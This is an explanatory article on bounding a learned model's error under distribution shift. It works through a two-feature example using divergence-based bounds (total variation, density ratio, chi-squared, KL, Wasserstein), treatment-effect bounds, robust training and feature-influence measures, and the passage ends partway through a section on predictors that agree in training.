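# Bounding a learned model's behaviour on inputs shifted from its training distribution

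## Why good results on training data do not settle behaviour on other inputs

In supervised learning, a program receives example inputs, each paired with the right answer, called a label, and searches for a function that reproduces the labels. The function it finds is the model. Statistics explains fairly well why a model that fits its examples should also do well on new ones from the same source, but new examples often come from a different source. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who trains a spam filter on an office mailbox and then copies its settings to a home computer. The filter is likely to mistake personal emails for spam there because nearly all its training mail was business mail.

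A bound under distribution shift is an upper limit on a model's error when its inputs come from a different distribution than its training data. It combines the model's error on the training distribution with some measure of how much the two distributions differ.

### Terms and an example

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the training inputs and labels come. For the office filter, it is the mail that reaches the office, mostly business letters, with few private ones. A *shifted distribution* is any other distribution on which someone uses or tests the model. The *labelling rule* f is the function that gives the intended label for each input. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of functions from which the learning method picks its model h. H could be all the straight lines across a chart, or all the functions a given neural network can compute with different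 weights.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define error as the probability that the model and the labelling rule disagree. The *training error* e(h) is this probability for inputs drawn from the training distribution, and the *shifted error* e′(h) is the probability for inputs drawn from the shifted distribution. The *sample error* ê(h) is instead the share of mistakes on the training examples themselves, and it is usually the only one of the three that anyone can measure directly.

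*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) gives an example with patients' ages and cholesterol levels as inputs and whether they will develop heart disease as the label. Patients at a hospital in Budapest supply the training distribution, and patients at one in Long Beach, California, supply the shifted distribution. The Long Beach patients differ in age, and a straight line that separates the sick from the healthy in Budapest does so poorly in Long Beach.

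Nobody knows the underlying probabilities for real patients, so this example is small enough to compute by hand. Each input has two yes/no features. Each feature is "yes" half the time, and the two agree in 90% of training cases. The correct label is the value of feature 1, so feature 2 should not affect the answer. However, the learned model outputs "yes" whenever at least one feature is "yes".

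| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Training probability | Intended label | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.45 | yes | yes |
| no | no | 0.45 | no | no |
| yes | no | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| no | yes | 0.05 | no | **yes** |

The model errs only in the last row, so its training error is 5%.

The probabilities are chosen for easy arithmetic, but the situation is familiar. *Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) discusses credit decisions in a population where older people have high incomes and young people have low ones. A lender may have good reason to use income but not to use age directly, yet predictors based on income, age or a mixture of both give nearly the same answers in this population. If feature 1 is "high income" and feature 2 is "older", the model in the table approves every older applicant, whatever their income.

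A learning method can return this model under ordinary conditions. The probability that a sample of 20 cases contains no example of the last row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. When the sample contains none, both "feature 1" and "feature 1 or feature 2" fit it perfectly.

### What an ordinary guarantee covers

An ordinary generalization guarantee bounds the gap between a model's error on the training sample, which we can observe, and its expected error over the training distribution, which we cannot. The proof is short and shows where the guarantee stops applying.

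Suppose someone fixes a function h before looking at any data. Each of the n training examples is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability e(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent tosses, puts the chance that the sample error misses e(h) by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2nε²). A learning method, however, chooses h after seeing the sample, and it may land on the one function that looks good there by luck. The remedy is to demand accuracy for every function in H at once and to add up the chances of failure, which gives 2|H|·exp(−2nε²) for a class of |H| functions. Set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε. The result, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves along these lines, is that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every h in H satisfies

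|e(h) − ê(h)| ≤ √( (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

In the two-feature example, H contains all 16 functions of two yes/no features. With δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 5.7 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.8 for 10,000. If the model errs on 5% of a sample of 1,000, its error rate on the training distribution is therefore at most 10.7%, with 95% confidence.

When the labelling rule belongs to H and the model makes no mistakes on the sample, Zhao also derives a bound that shrinks faster as the sample grows: the model's error rate on the training distribution is at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. If the lender's model fitted all 20 cases in a sample, the lender could conclude that it errs on at most 29% of applicants like those in the sample. The model's true error rate on such applicants is 5%, so the bound is correct but loose.

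The standard bound applies only to new draws from the training distribution. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value, and the expected value of the sample error ê(h) is e(h), the error on the training distribution. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give this as the reason the bound fails across distributions: it does not limit the difference between the sample error and the error under another distribution. More training data does not help, because for a fixed model h, a larger sample brings ê(h) closer to e(h) but leaves e′(h), the error under the other distribution, unchanged.

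A function can fit all the training data and still be wrong on every input of a kind that training never produces. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. One function that fits these photographs identifies the animal correctly whatever the pixel's colour. Another gives the same answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both have zero training error, and a network can represent the second nearly as easily as the first, but the second is wrong on every photograph with a yellow pixel. Aaronson and colleagues do not think that anyone seriously expects a practical system to fail in this way, but they object that the classical theorems cannot explain why it would not.

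Better analysis of the same training data cannot settle how a model behaves on inputs that never occur in training. Two labelling rules can agree everywhere except on a set of inputs with zero probability in training, where they give opposite labels. Both rules produce the same training data, so a learning method has no basis for returning different models. Whatever model it returns is wrong on each input in the set under one rule or the other, and Zhao concludes that no method using training data alone can guarantee low shifted error under both. The two-feature example avoids this problem only because mismatched combinations do occur in training, though rarely. If the features had agreed in every training case, "feature 1 or feature 2" would have had no training error, and no training sample, however large, would have shown that it was wrong.

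### Shifted inputs and changed labels

One reason a model can do worse on data from a new setting is *covariate shift*, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. Kouw and Loog give the example of a survey, carried out on a city's main square, that asks whether the city is overpopulated. Most respondents live in the crowded centre and mostly answer "yes", while few come from the outskirts, where people would answer "no". Surveying door to door would change the mix of respondents without changing anyone's opinion.

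The other possibility is that the labels change. In another of their examples, a system uses a flu patient's age, health and circumstances to predict whether the outcome will be "remission" or "complications". By the time the system is tested, the hospital counts more conditions as complications, so some of the correct labels are different even though the patients are the same. In the two-feature example, this would happen if the lender decided that age should determine the correct label instead of income. The applicants' probabilities would stay the same, but a model that follows feature 1 perfectly would now err on 10% of applicants.

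This difference affects what data a bound can use. Covariate shift changes the inputs, so unlabelled data from the shifted distribution can reveal it. A change in how inputs are labelled may not show in the inputs, and Kouw and Loog point out that correcting for it is impossible without labelled examples from the shifted distribution. For example, charts of age and cholesterol from Budapest and Long Beach can establish that the patients differ, but not that a patient of a given age and cholesterol level runs the same risk in both cities. Treating the hospital data as covariate shift assumes that the risk is the same. The two-feature example is covariate shift by construction, since the labelling rule remains "feature 1".

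### Averages, single inputs and vacuous bounds

Training error and shifted error are both averages, so an error of 5% may mean that the model fails occasionally on every kind of input, or that it always fails on one rare kind, as in the last row of the table. The rare inputs can be the ones that matter, as in breast cancer screening, where the great majority of women tested show no sign of the disease. Kouw and Loog note that a classifier that always outputs "healthy" would have a low error there but miss every patient with cancer.

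A guarantee for every input is much stronger than an average-case bound, because it rules out error on even the rarest input. Bounding the error on all shifted distributions at once would require such a guarantee. If the model errs on even one input, some distribution puts all its weight on that input, and the model's error on that distribution is 100%. An average-case bound must therefore specify the shifted distribution, or at least restrict the family it may come from. Zhao makes the same point about defining robustness as the worst error over a family of environments. Too large a family makes the goal impossible because it includes environments with arbitrary labels, and too small a family may omit the shift that occurs.

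Even a correct bound on a well-chosen distribution may be worthless. A *vacuous* bound holds but excludes nothing. With three examples in place of 1,000, the formula above allows a gap of 104 percentage points between sample error and training error, which is true of any model whatever. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) has the starker illustration of a network that reads handwritten digits, with a guarantee that it errs less than 500% of the time. (For yes/no labels the practical threshold is lower still, since a coin toss errs half the time.)

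For a long time, error bounds for neural networks were usually vacuous. A network's class of functions is infinite, so theorists replace the count |H| with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, observe that this dimension is typically at least the number of adjustable parameters, so these bounds need as many training examples as parameters before they fall below 100%. They used a different method to compute what were, to their knowledge, the first non-vacuous error bounds for networks with far more parameters than examples. Their networks had millions of parameters and some randomness in the weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) removes some of the earlier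 restrictions by deriving bounds for unmodified networks that can be computed from the training set.

That progress concerns new draws from the training distribution. A bound on error under shift can also become vacuous because it must include a term for the distance between the training and shifted distributions. Aaronson and colleagues note that in the red and yellow pixel case this term can take its largest possible value, although nearly everyone would expect the network to cope. A vacuous bound is therefore no evidence about whether the model will fail or cope.

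### The counterfactual distribution

The *counterfactual distribution* for a feature is a shifted distribution that separates the feature from others correlated with it in the training data. Each sample is an input from the training distribution with that feature's value replaced by one drawn from the feature's own overall frequencies, while the other features keep their values. Sen and colleagues use this distribution to measure how much a model's output depends on a single feature. In the credit example, each applicant gets a new age, picked at random from the ages in the population, but keeps the same income. Well-paid young applicants and badly paid old ones, rare in the training data, become common.

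With two features the probabilities follow by multiplication. Redrawing feature 2 makes it independent of feature 1, so the chance of "no" on feature 1 together with "yes" on feature 2 is the chance of the one times the chance of the other:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The same product gives 0.25 for each of the other three combinations, and redrawing feature 1 instead of feature 2 gives the same result. Each feature is still "yes" half the time. The only change is that the two features now agree 50% of the time instead of 90%.

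The labelling rule and the model haven't changed. The model still errs only on inputs with "no" on feature 1 and "yes" on feature 2, but these now make up 25% of all inputs instead of 5%, so its error rises from 5% to 25%. A model that had learned to label by feature 1 alone would have had 0% error on both distributions.

Anyone with the full table can read off the 25% error. No such table exists for a real model, because there are too many inputs to list and the intended label is unknown for most of them. A developer may instead have an estimate of the training error and some knowledge of the two distributions. In the example, these are an error of 5%, training probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and counterfactual probabilities of 0.25 each, with no indication of which combination the model gets wrong. How much of the rise from 5% to 25% could the developer have predicted from those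 figures alone?

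## Measures of divergence and the error bounds they give

In this small example, the developer could have predicted all of it. The model always gives the same output for the same input, so it gets each row of the table either entirely right or entirely wrong. Only the two mismatched rows have a training probability of 0.05, and whichever one the model gets wrong has a probability of 0.25 under the counterfactual distribution.

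With real inputs, the usual approach replaces the table with a single number, a *divergence*, which measures how far apart the two distributions are.

### The change-of-measure argument

Let E be the set of inputs on which the model's output differs from the intended label. The training error e(h) is the probability of E under the training distribution, and the shifted error e′(h) is its probability under the shifted distribution. Bounding the shifted error therefore means limiting how much the probability of E can grow from the first distribution to the second. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, call results of this form change-of-measure inequalities.

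Write p(x) and p′(x) for the training and shifted probabilities of an input x, and r(x) = p′(x)/p(x) for its density ratio. If every shifted input can also occur in training, then

e′(h) = Σ p′(x) = Σ r(x)·p(x), with both sums over the inputs in E.

*f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) states this identity for the average of any function, and Kouw and Loog use it to write the shifted error as an average over training data that weights each mistake by r(x). In the two-feature example, r is 5 on the mismatched rows and 0.56 on the matched ones. The model's mistakes make up 5% of training cases, so they make up 5 × 5% = 25% of counterfactual cases. Usually nobody knows which inputs are in E, so a bound has to replace r(x) with something that holds for every possible E.

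The argument requires E to be the same set under both distributions, which covariate shift guarantees. If the labels change too, E must be a set of input-label pairs, and the divergence must compare the distributions of those pairs.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. The set of mistakes is one such event, which already proves that

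e′(h) ≤ e(h) + TV.

The same idea works for bounded losses other than a count of mistakes. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that if the total variation distance between two distributions is small, any bounded function has a similar average under both.

The event with the largest difference consists of all inputs more likely under the shifted distribution. In the example, these are the two mismatched rows, whose combined probability rises from 0.10 to 0.50. The distance is therefore 0.40, and the bound on the shifted error is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45.

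The true figure is 0.25. The bound is loose because the model errs on only one of the two rows that make up the distance. A model that outputs feature 2 errs on both, so its error rises from 10% to 50% and the bound is exact.

Total variation adds the same amount to the error bound however good the model is. A model that outputs feature 1 makes no mistakes under either distribution, but the bound only guarantees an error of at most 40%. If the two distributions have no inputs in common, as in the red and yellow pixel case, the distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound is vacuous. Total variation also counts differences on events that cannot be the set of mistakes of any model under consideration. Divergences restricted to a hypothesis class leave these events out.

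### The maximum density ratio

Let R be the largest value of r(x) over all inputs. Putting R in place of r(x) in the identity gives

e′(h) = Σ r(x)·p(x) ≤ R·Σ p(x) = R·e(h), again summing over E.

In the example, R is 5, so the bound is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The model attains this bound because it errs only where the ratio is largest. The bound is proportional to the training error, so it is zero for a model with no training error.

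The weakness is that a single input can determine R. If the shifted distribution ever produces an input that has zero probability in training, R is infinite, however rare that input is. Ratios also multiply across features. Suppose that ten independent features each have a ratio of up to 2. The ratio for the whole input can then reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the bound is vacuous unless the training error is below 0.1%. (A ratio computed only over the features that the model uses may be much smaller.)

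Liu and colleagues give an inequality that contains both bounds. For any number γ of at least 1,

e′(h) ≤ γ·e(h) + E_γ, where E_γ = Σ max(p′(x) − γ·p(x), 0) over all inputs.

Summing p′(x) − γ·p(x) over the inputs that h gets wrong gives e′(h) − γ·e(h). This cannot exceed E_γ, the sum of the positive terms over all inputs, so e′(h) ≤ γ·e(h) + E_γ. Setting γ = 1 gives the total variation bound, and setting γ = R makes E_γ zero, which gives the ratio bound.

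Intermediate values of γ help when a few inputs have extreme ratios. Suppose 1% of shifted inputs never occur in training, and the ratio is at most 2 for all the others. Then R is infinite, but with γ = 2 a model with a training error of 5% has a shifted error of at most 2 × 5% + 1% = 11%. An older result, the strong converse lemma, uses, in place of E_γ, the probability that a shifted input has a ratio above γ. Liu and colleagues point out that this probability measures how often the ratio exceeds γ but not by how much. In the two-feature example with γ = 3, the older lemma gives a bound of 65% and their inequality gives 35%.

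### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence of the shifted distribution from the training distribution averages the squared distance of the density ratio from 1:

χ² = Σ p(x)·(r(x) − 1)².

It gives the bound

e′(h) ≤ e(h) + √( χ²·e(h)·(1 − e(h)) ).

To prove the bound, let m(x) be 1 if the model errs on x and 0 otherwise. Over the training distribution, m has mean e(h) and variance e(h)(1 − e(h)). The identity gives e′(h) − e(h) as the training average of (r − 1)·m, which equals the training average of (r − 1)·(m − e(h)) because r − 1 averages to zero. The average squares of these two factors are χ² and the variance of m, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality |e′(h) − e(h)| is at most √(χ² · e(h)(1 − e(h))).

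In the example, the mismatched rows contribute 0.10 × (5 − 1)² = 1.60 and the matched rows 0.18, so χ² is 1.78. The bound is 0.05 + √(1.78 × 0.0475) = 0.34. If the proof did not subtract e(h), the bound would use the average square of m instead of its variance and rise to 0.35. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities* (2020) derives chi-squared inequalities of both kinds and also finds the variance form tighter.

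Because chi-squared is an average, a large ratio on a rare input can affect it much less than it affects R. But like R, it is infinite if the shifted distribution contains an input that training never produces.

Chi-squared and the maximum ratio belong to the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order α. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) proves a bound for every α above 1, using Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy-Schwarz. The order-2 bound uses 1 + χ² and equals √(2.78 × 0.05) = 0.37 in the example, and the infinite-order bound uses the maximum ratio.

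These bounds cannot be improved much. For any training distribution and model, one can construct a shifted distribution by multiplying the probability of every mistake by the same factor and scaling down the probability of everything else. For order 2 and the divergence in the example, the model's error on this shifted distribution is 30%, not far below the 37% bound.

The same kind of reweighting attains the chi-squared bound exactly. Multiplying the probability of the example's last row by 6.8 and shrinking the other three in proportion gives a new distribution that also has a χ² of 1.78, and the model errs on 34% of it. A developer who has only the training error and χ² therefore cannot prove an error bound below 34%, although the true counterfactual error is 25%.

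### Kullback-Leibler divergence and Pinsker's inequality

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the training distribution to the shifted one is

KL = Σ p(x)·ln( p(x)/p′(x) ),

in units called nats. Pinsker's inequality states that TV ≤ √(KL/2), and together with the total variation bound it gives

e′(h) ≤ e(h) + √(KL/2).

The proof first sorts all inputs into two groups, an event A and everything else, and keeps only the probability of each group. Merging inputs in this way cannot increase the divergence, a fact called the data-processing inequality. If A has probability a in training and b after the shift, then KL is at least the divergence between two biased coins with those probabilities:

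kl(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

This divergence is in turn at least 2(a − b)². Both expressions are zero when b = a, and their derivatives with respect to b are (b − a)/(b(1 − b)) and 4(b − a). Since b(1 − b) is never more than 1/4, the divergence grows at least as fast as 2(a − b)² as b moves away from a. If A is the event with the largest difference in probability, then |a − b| equals TV, which completes the proof.

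In the example, KL is 0.368 nats, so Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.43 and the shifted error to 0.48. This error limit is necessarily looser than the one given by the total variation distance itself, but KL can be easier to work with. For a counterfactual distribution, KL equals the mutual information between the redrawn feature and the others, a standard measure of statistical dependence.

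The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. From the counterfactual distribution to the training distribution, it is 0.511 nats, and the error bound is 0.56. The divergence from one distribution to another is infinite if the first contains inputs that the second lacks. The divergence from training to shifted can therefore be infinite because of inputs that are absent from the shifted distribution and cannot contribute to error on it. In either direction, Pinsker's bound is vacuous when the divergence is 2 nats or more.

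Some of the loss is avoidable. If the event A is the set of mistakes, the merging step gives kl(e(h), e′(h)) ≤ KL, and the bound is the largest e′(h) that satisfies this. In the example it is 0.42, compared with 0.45 from total variation. Liu and colleagues use this one step to derive their inequalities for many divergences, and show that no other test function would give a tighter bound on an event's probability from such a divergence.

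### Wasserstein distance

The measures so far ignore how similar two inputs are. Suppose a hospital recalibrates its equipment and every cholesterol reading rises slightly, so that no new reading exactly matches an old one. The total variation distance is then 1, although a sensible model would hardly change its predictions.

The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It yields a bound if the loss is *Lipschitz*, meaning that between any two inputs it changes by at most a constant L times the distance between them:

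average shifted loss ≤ average training loss + L·W.

The proof pairs each piece of shifted probability with the training input it came from. The losses in a pair differ by at most L times the distance moved. Averaging over the pairs and choosing the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the bound.

In the two-feature example, let changing one feature count as a distance of 1. A probability of 0.20 must move from each matched row to a neighbouring row, so W is 0.40. Neighbouring rows differ by at most one mistake, so L is 1 and the bound is 0.45.

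The Wasserstein bound fails for ordinary error counts on continuous inputs, because the loss jumps between 0 and 1 where the model changes its answer, and no finite Lipschitz constant L exists for a function with such a jump. The bound is therefore mostly useful for smoother losses, such as the absolute difference between a predicted and a true number.

### The bounds on the two-feature example

Here are the results for the original model and for the model that outputs feature 2.

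| Measure | Value | Bound for "feature 1 or feature 2" (true error 0.25) | Bound for "feature 2" (true error 0.50) | Value if the features always agree in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Maximum density ratio | 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 1.78 | 0.34 | 0.50 | infinite |
| Kullback-Leibler with Pinsker | 0.368 nats | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.693 nats |
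| Kullback-Leibler without Pinsker | 0.368 nats | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.693 nats |
| Wasserstein | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the model that outputs feature 2, every bound except Pinsker's is exact. The density ratio is 5 on all of that model's mistakes and 0.56 everywhere else, so sorting the inputs into mistakes and correct answers loses no information about the ratio. The original model errs on only one of the two inputs with a ratio of 5, and most of the bounds have to allow for more of its mistakes falling on high-ratio inputs.

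The maximum ratio gives the tightest bound here because the training error is low. But a model that errs only when both features are "yes" has a training error of 45%, which gives a ratio bound of 225% and a total variation bound of 85%. Its true error on the shifted distribution is 25%. All these bounds hold at once, so a developer can compute several and keep the smallest.

If the features always agree in training, the mismatched rows have zero training probability, so the maximum ratio and chi-squared both become infinite. Total variation rises only to 0.50. A model that outputs feature 2 then has no training error and a shifted error of 50%. This equals the total variation bound, which therefore guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

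### Bounds for treatment effects

Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate what a treatment would have done for patients who did not receive it. Each patient has one outcome with the treatment and another without it, but the records contain only one. If doctors mostly treat older patients, age and treatment are correlated in the data, as the two features are in the example.

*Bounding and Minimizing Counterfactual Error* (Shalit, Johansson and Sontag, 2016) bounds a model's loss on the missing outcomes. Its shifted distribution keeps each patient's characteristics and flips the treatment, whereas the counterfactual distribution in the two-feature example redraws a feature at random. Flipping is the more severe change, since flipping feature 2 in that example would make 90% of cases mismatched and raise the original model's error to 45%.

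Their model first converts a patient's characteristics into a new *representation* and then predicts the outcome from that representation and the treatment. If a fraction u of patients receive the treatment, the bound has the form

counterfactual loss ≤ factual loss + 2·D,

where D measures the difference between the treated group, weighted by u, and the untreated group, weighted by 1 − u. Flipping swaps the two weighted groups. The loss can therefore change once through the predictions for treatment and once through those for no treatment, which accounts for the factor of 2. In a randomized trial that treats half the patients, the groups have the same distribution and D is zero.

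D compares the groups after the conversion, so a model can lower it by learning a representation in which they look alike. This is safe only if the representation is one-to-one, meaning that it gives different patients different descriptions. Suppose age alone determines the outcome, and doctors treat all the old patients and none of the young. A representation that discards age makes the groups identical and D zero. A model that predicts the old patients' outcome for anyone treated and the young patients' outcome for anyone untreated has no factual loss, but it is wrong about every patient once the treatments are flipped. Shalit and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the representation is one-to-one and smooth.

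Their Wasserstein version multiplies the distance by a constant that depends on how unevenly the representation stretches its inputs and how sharply the true outcomes vary between patients. Nobody can determine the second quantity from the data. In practice, they use the bound as an objective, training networks to minimize the factual loss plus a multiple of the distance between the groups.

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression*, use chi-squared instead, with the two distributions in the opposite order. Without any reweighting of the data, their bound on the loss over all patients, if everyone received the treatment, is

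full loss ≤ loss on treated patients + λΔ + σ²/(4λ), for any λ > 0.

Here σ² is the variance of the loss over the whole population, and Δ is the population average of (q/q̄ − 1)², where q is a patient's chance of receiving the treatment and q̄ is the average chance. Δ measures how far the data are from a randomized trial, in which it would be zero.

Reversing the order keeps Δ finite even when some patients have no chance of treatment, because each such patient contributes only (0 − 1)² = 1. Most work on causal inference has to assume that every patient has some chance of treatment. In the two-feature example, the reversed chi-squared is 0.64, and it rises only to 1 when the features always agree.

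The drawback is that σ² depends on unobserved outcomes, but for yes/no errors it is at most 1/4. Using that value, the best choice of λ gives extra terms of √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.40 and a bound of 0.45, compared with 0.75 when λ is fixed at 1. Csillag and colleagues report that tuning λ tightened their bounds by a factor of more than 30 in one case.

Tests of the bound used partly simulated data, where the outcomes with and without treatment are both available for every patient. The bound almost matched the true loss on two data sets, one close to a randomized trial and one where unrecorded factors influenced who received treatment. On a third, where all such factors were recorded, the gap was wider, but the bound had the same order of magnitude as the true loss. A 2022 bound by Johansson, Shalit and others was several orders of magnitude looser on all three.

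These results are for a version of the bound that uses the true treatment probabilities, which are known in a simulation but usually not in a real study. Csillag and colleagues also derive a version that replaces Δ with a quantity computable from data, using any model that predicts who receives treatment. This version is looser, and the quantity that replaces Δ does not fall to zero even for a randomized trial. They applied it to voice recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, to compare models that estimate the effect of sex on the disease's progression. Models built on random forests looked clearly best on the observed data alone, but after adding the bound, the researchers could no longer separate them from models built on gradient boosting. The comparison relied on an assumed upper limit for the variance, which they set well above the variance in the observed data.

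### Ordinary and robust training under shift

After ordinary training, a model's error on shifted inputs can be as large as its training error multiplied by the density ratio, even though training does not aim to place mistakes where they do the most harm. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows this for regression, in which the model predicts a number, when the hypothesis class is *misspecified*, meaning that it does not contain the true function, only one within a distance ε of it at every input.

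Suppose ε is 0.1 and the class contains two functions. The first is off by 0.1 everywhere, so its average squared error is 0.01. The second is exactly right on 96% of training inputs and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the other 4%, so its average is just below 0.01. Ordinary training minimizes average squared error, so it picks the second function. If the shifted distribution then consists entirely of inputs from the 4%, the density ratio there is 25 and the second function's average squared error rises to almost 0.25, about 25 times its training value, while the first function's would still be 0.01.

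More training data does not help, because the second function is better on average over the training distribution. Amortila and colleagues prove that such examples exist for every density ratio whose square root, multiplied by ε, is at most 1/2. They also prove an upper bound for ordinary training that matches up to a constant factor, apart from an added term due to limited data, which shrinks as the sample grows.

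The amplification comes from the training method, since the class contains a function that avoids it. Amortila and colleagues propose a method that compares each pair of functions only on inputs where their predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 leaves only the 4% region, where the function that is off by 0.1 has clearly lower error. With enough data, the squared error of their method is at most a constant times ε² under any shift with a bounded density ratio, whatever that ratio is. The guarantee requires the class to contain a function that is close to the truth everywhere. If that function is close only on average over the training distribution, no method that must choose a function from the class can avoid the amplification.

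*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) carries out a similar analysis with the Wasserstein distance. For ordinary training, the shift adds at most L·W to the bound, and the paper gives an example where it adds exactly that much. The loss is |1 − xz|, where x is the decision that training chooses and z is the data. All the training data have z = 1, so ordinary training chooses x = 1 and has no loss. If z moves to 3, the loss becomes 2, which equals the distance moved.

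They compare this with two robust methods. *Distributionally robust optimization* minimizes the worst average loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training data. Its bound counts only the part of the shift beyond ρ, but adds a penalty that grows with ρ. *Robust satisficing* accepts a training loss up to ε above the minimum so that it can minimize the rate at which the loss can grow as the distribution moves away from the training data. Its bound replaces L with that lower rate and adds ε.

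In the example, distributionally robust optimization with ρ = 0.5 still gives x = 1, so it has the same loss as ordinary training, and the penalty cancels the reduction in its bound. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 gives x = 0.4. Its loss without any shift is 0.6, which is higher than that of ordinary training. When z moves to 3, its loss is 0.2 and its bound is 1.4.

Whether distributionally robust optimization or robust satisficing has the better guarantee depends on what the developer knows about the shift. If the developer knows its size but not its direction, setting ρ to that size removes the shift term from the bound for distributionally robust optimization, while the bound for robust satisficing keeps one. If the developer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, robust satisficing can have the smaller bound. Li and colleagues also compared actual costs in an inventory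 problem in which demand rises after training. Robust satisficing cost less when early orders were cheap and the planner greatly underestimated the rise. The advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and it reversed when the planner overestimated the rise.

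## How far the influence of a feature can stray from the intended one

The bounds so far limit how often a model errs after a shift, but not which features it relies on. The model in the two-feature example approves every older applicant, whatever their income. A regulator might object to that even if such applicants were too rare to affect the error rate. To check for such reliance, the lender needs to measure how strongly a feature affects the model's output and compare that with how strongly it affects the labelling rule's output.

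### Definition of feature influence

*Feature influence* is the probability that the model's output changes when one feature is redrawn as in the counterfactual distribution. Each trial to estimate it runs the model on an input drawn from the training distribution, then again with that feature's value replaced by its value in a second, independently drawn input. The estimate is the share of trials in which the two outputs differ.

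Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) introduced the measure in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* to find out which inputs a decision-making system uses without looking inside it. In one of their examples, a moving company screens job applicants with a classifier that receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. An analyst finds that the classifier approves 20% of women. When he replaces every woman's gender with a random value, the approval rate stays the same, but when he randomizes lifting ability instead, the rate rises. He concludes that lifting ability has more influence than gender on whether the classifier approves women.

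Datta and colleagues define influence on any *quantity of interest*, such as the approval rate of women or the difference in approval rates between two groups. For feature influence, the quantity is whether each individual would still get the same output, and they describe this influence as the average probability that a feature is *pivotal* to the decision.

In the two-feature example, the model outputs "yes" if either feature is "yes", so feature 2 matters only when feature 1 is "no". That is half the time, and redrawing feature 2 then changes its value half the time, so its influence is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The influence of feature 1 is also 0.25, for the same reason. The labelling rule follows feature 1 alone, which gives feature 1 an influence of 0.5 and feature 2 an influence of 0. (No yes/no feature can have an influence above 0.5, because a redraw leaves its value unchanged at least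 half the time.)

Measuring a feature's influence on the model's output requires inputs and the ability to run the model, but no labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 trials are enough to estimate an influence to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the data set. The feature's influence on the label is harder to measure because nobody can run the labelling rule on a redrawn input. Someone has to label that input or know in advance what the influence should be, as when a lender decides that age should have none.

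### Influence, correlation and importance for accuracy

A feature can be strongly correlated with the label without influencing it. Feature 2 matches the label in 90% of training cases, a correlation of 0.8, but the labelling rule does not depend on it.

Correlation with the model's output is also a poor guide to what the model uses. Datta and colleagues trained several classifiers with and without gender as an input. For a logistic regression that predicts income from census data, removing gender lowered the correlation between gender and the output only from 0.218 to 0.215, while the influence of gender fell from 0.036 to 0. For a support vector machine that predicts whether young people have been arrested, the correlation rose from 0.247 to 0.260, while the influence fell from 0.149 to 0.

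The correlations persist because other inputs carry information about gender. An influence of zero therefore does not prove that a classifier treats men and women alike. Datta and colleagues warn that withholding a protected attribute is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Influence also differs from importance for accuracy. The usual measure of importance is Leo Breiman's *permutation importance* from 2001, which shuffles one feature's values across the data and records how much the model's loss rises. The shuffling amounts to the same redraw, but permutation importance is based on comparing the new outputs with the labels, whereas influence is based on comparing them with the old outputs. In the example, both features have an influence of 0.25, but redrawing feature 1 raises the error by 0.25 and redrawing feature 2 raises it by 0.20. The difference can be much larger if the labels are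 coin tosses. A model that outputs feature 2 would then be right half the time before and after the shuffle, so feature 2 would have an importance of zero and an influence of 0.5.

The two measures are equal for a model that makes no mistakes, since its old outputs are the labels. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves this for squared loss, which for yes/no outputs is the same as counting changed outputs.

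### Three predictors that agree in training

In the credit example of Sen and colleagues, the predictors based on income, on age and on a mixture of both give nearly the same predictions. But if an applicant's income varies while their age stays fixed, the income predictor's output changes and the age predictor's does not. Few real applicants have such mismatched ages and incomes, so a method that minimizes training error can return any of the three predictors.

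The two-feature example has counterparts of all three, with the original model as the mixture.

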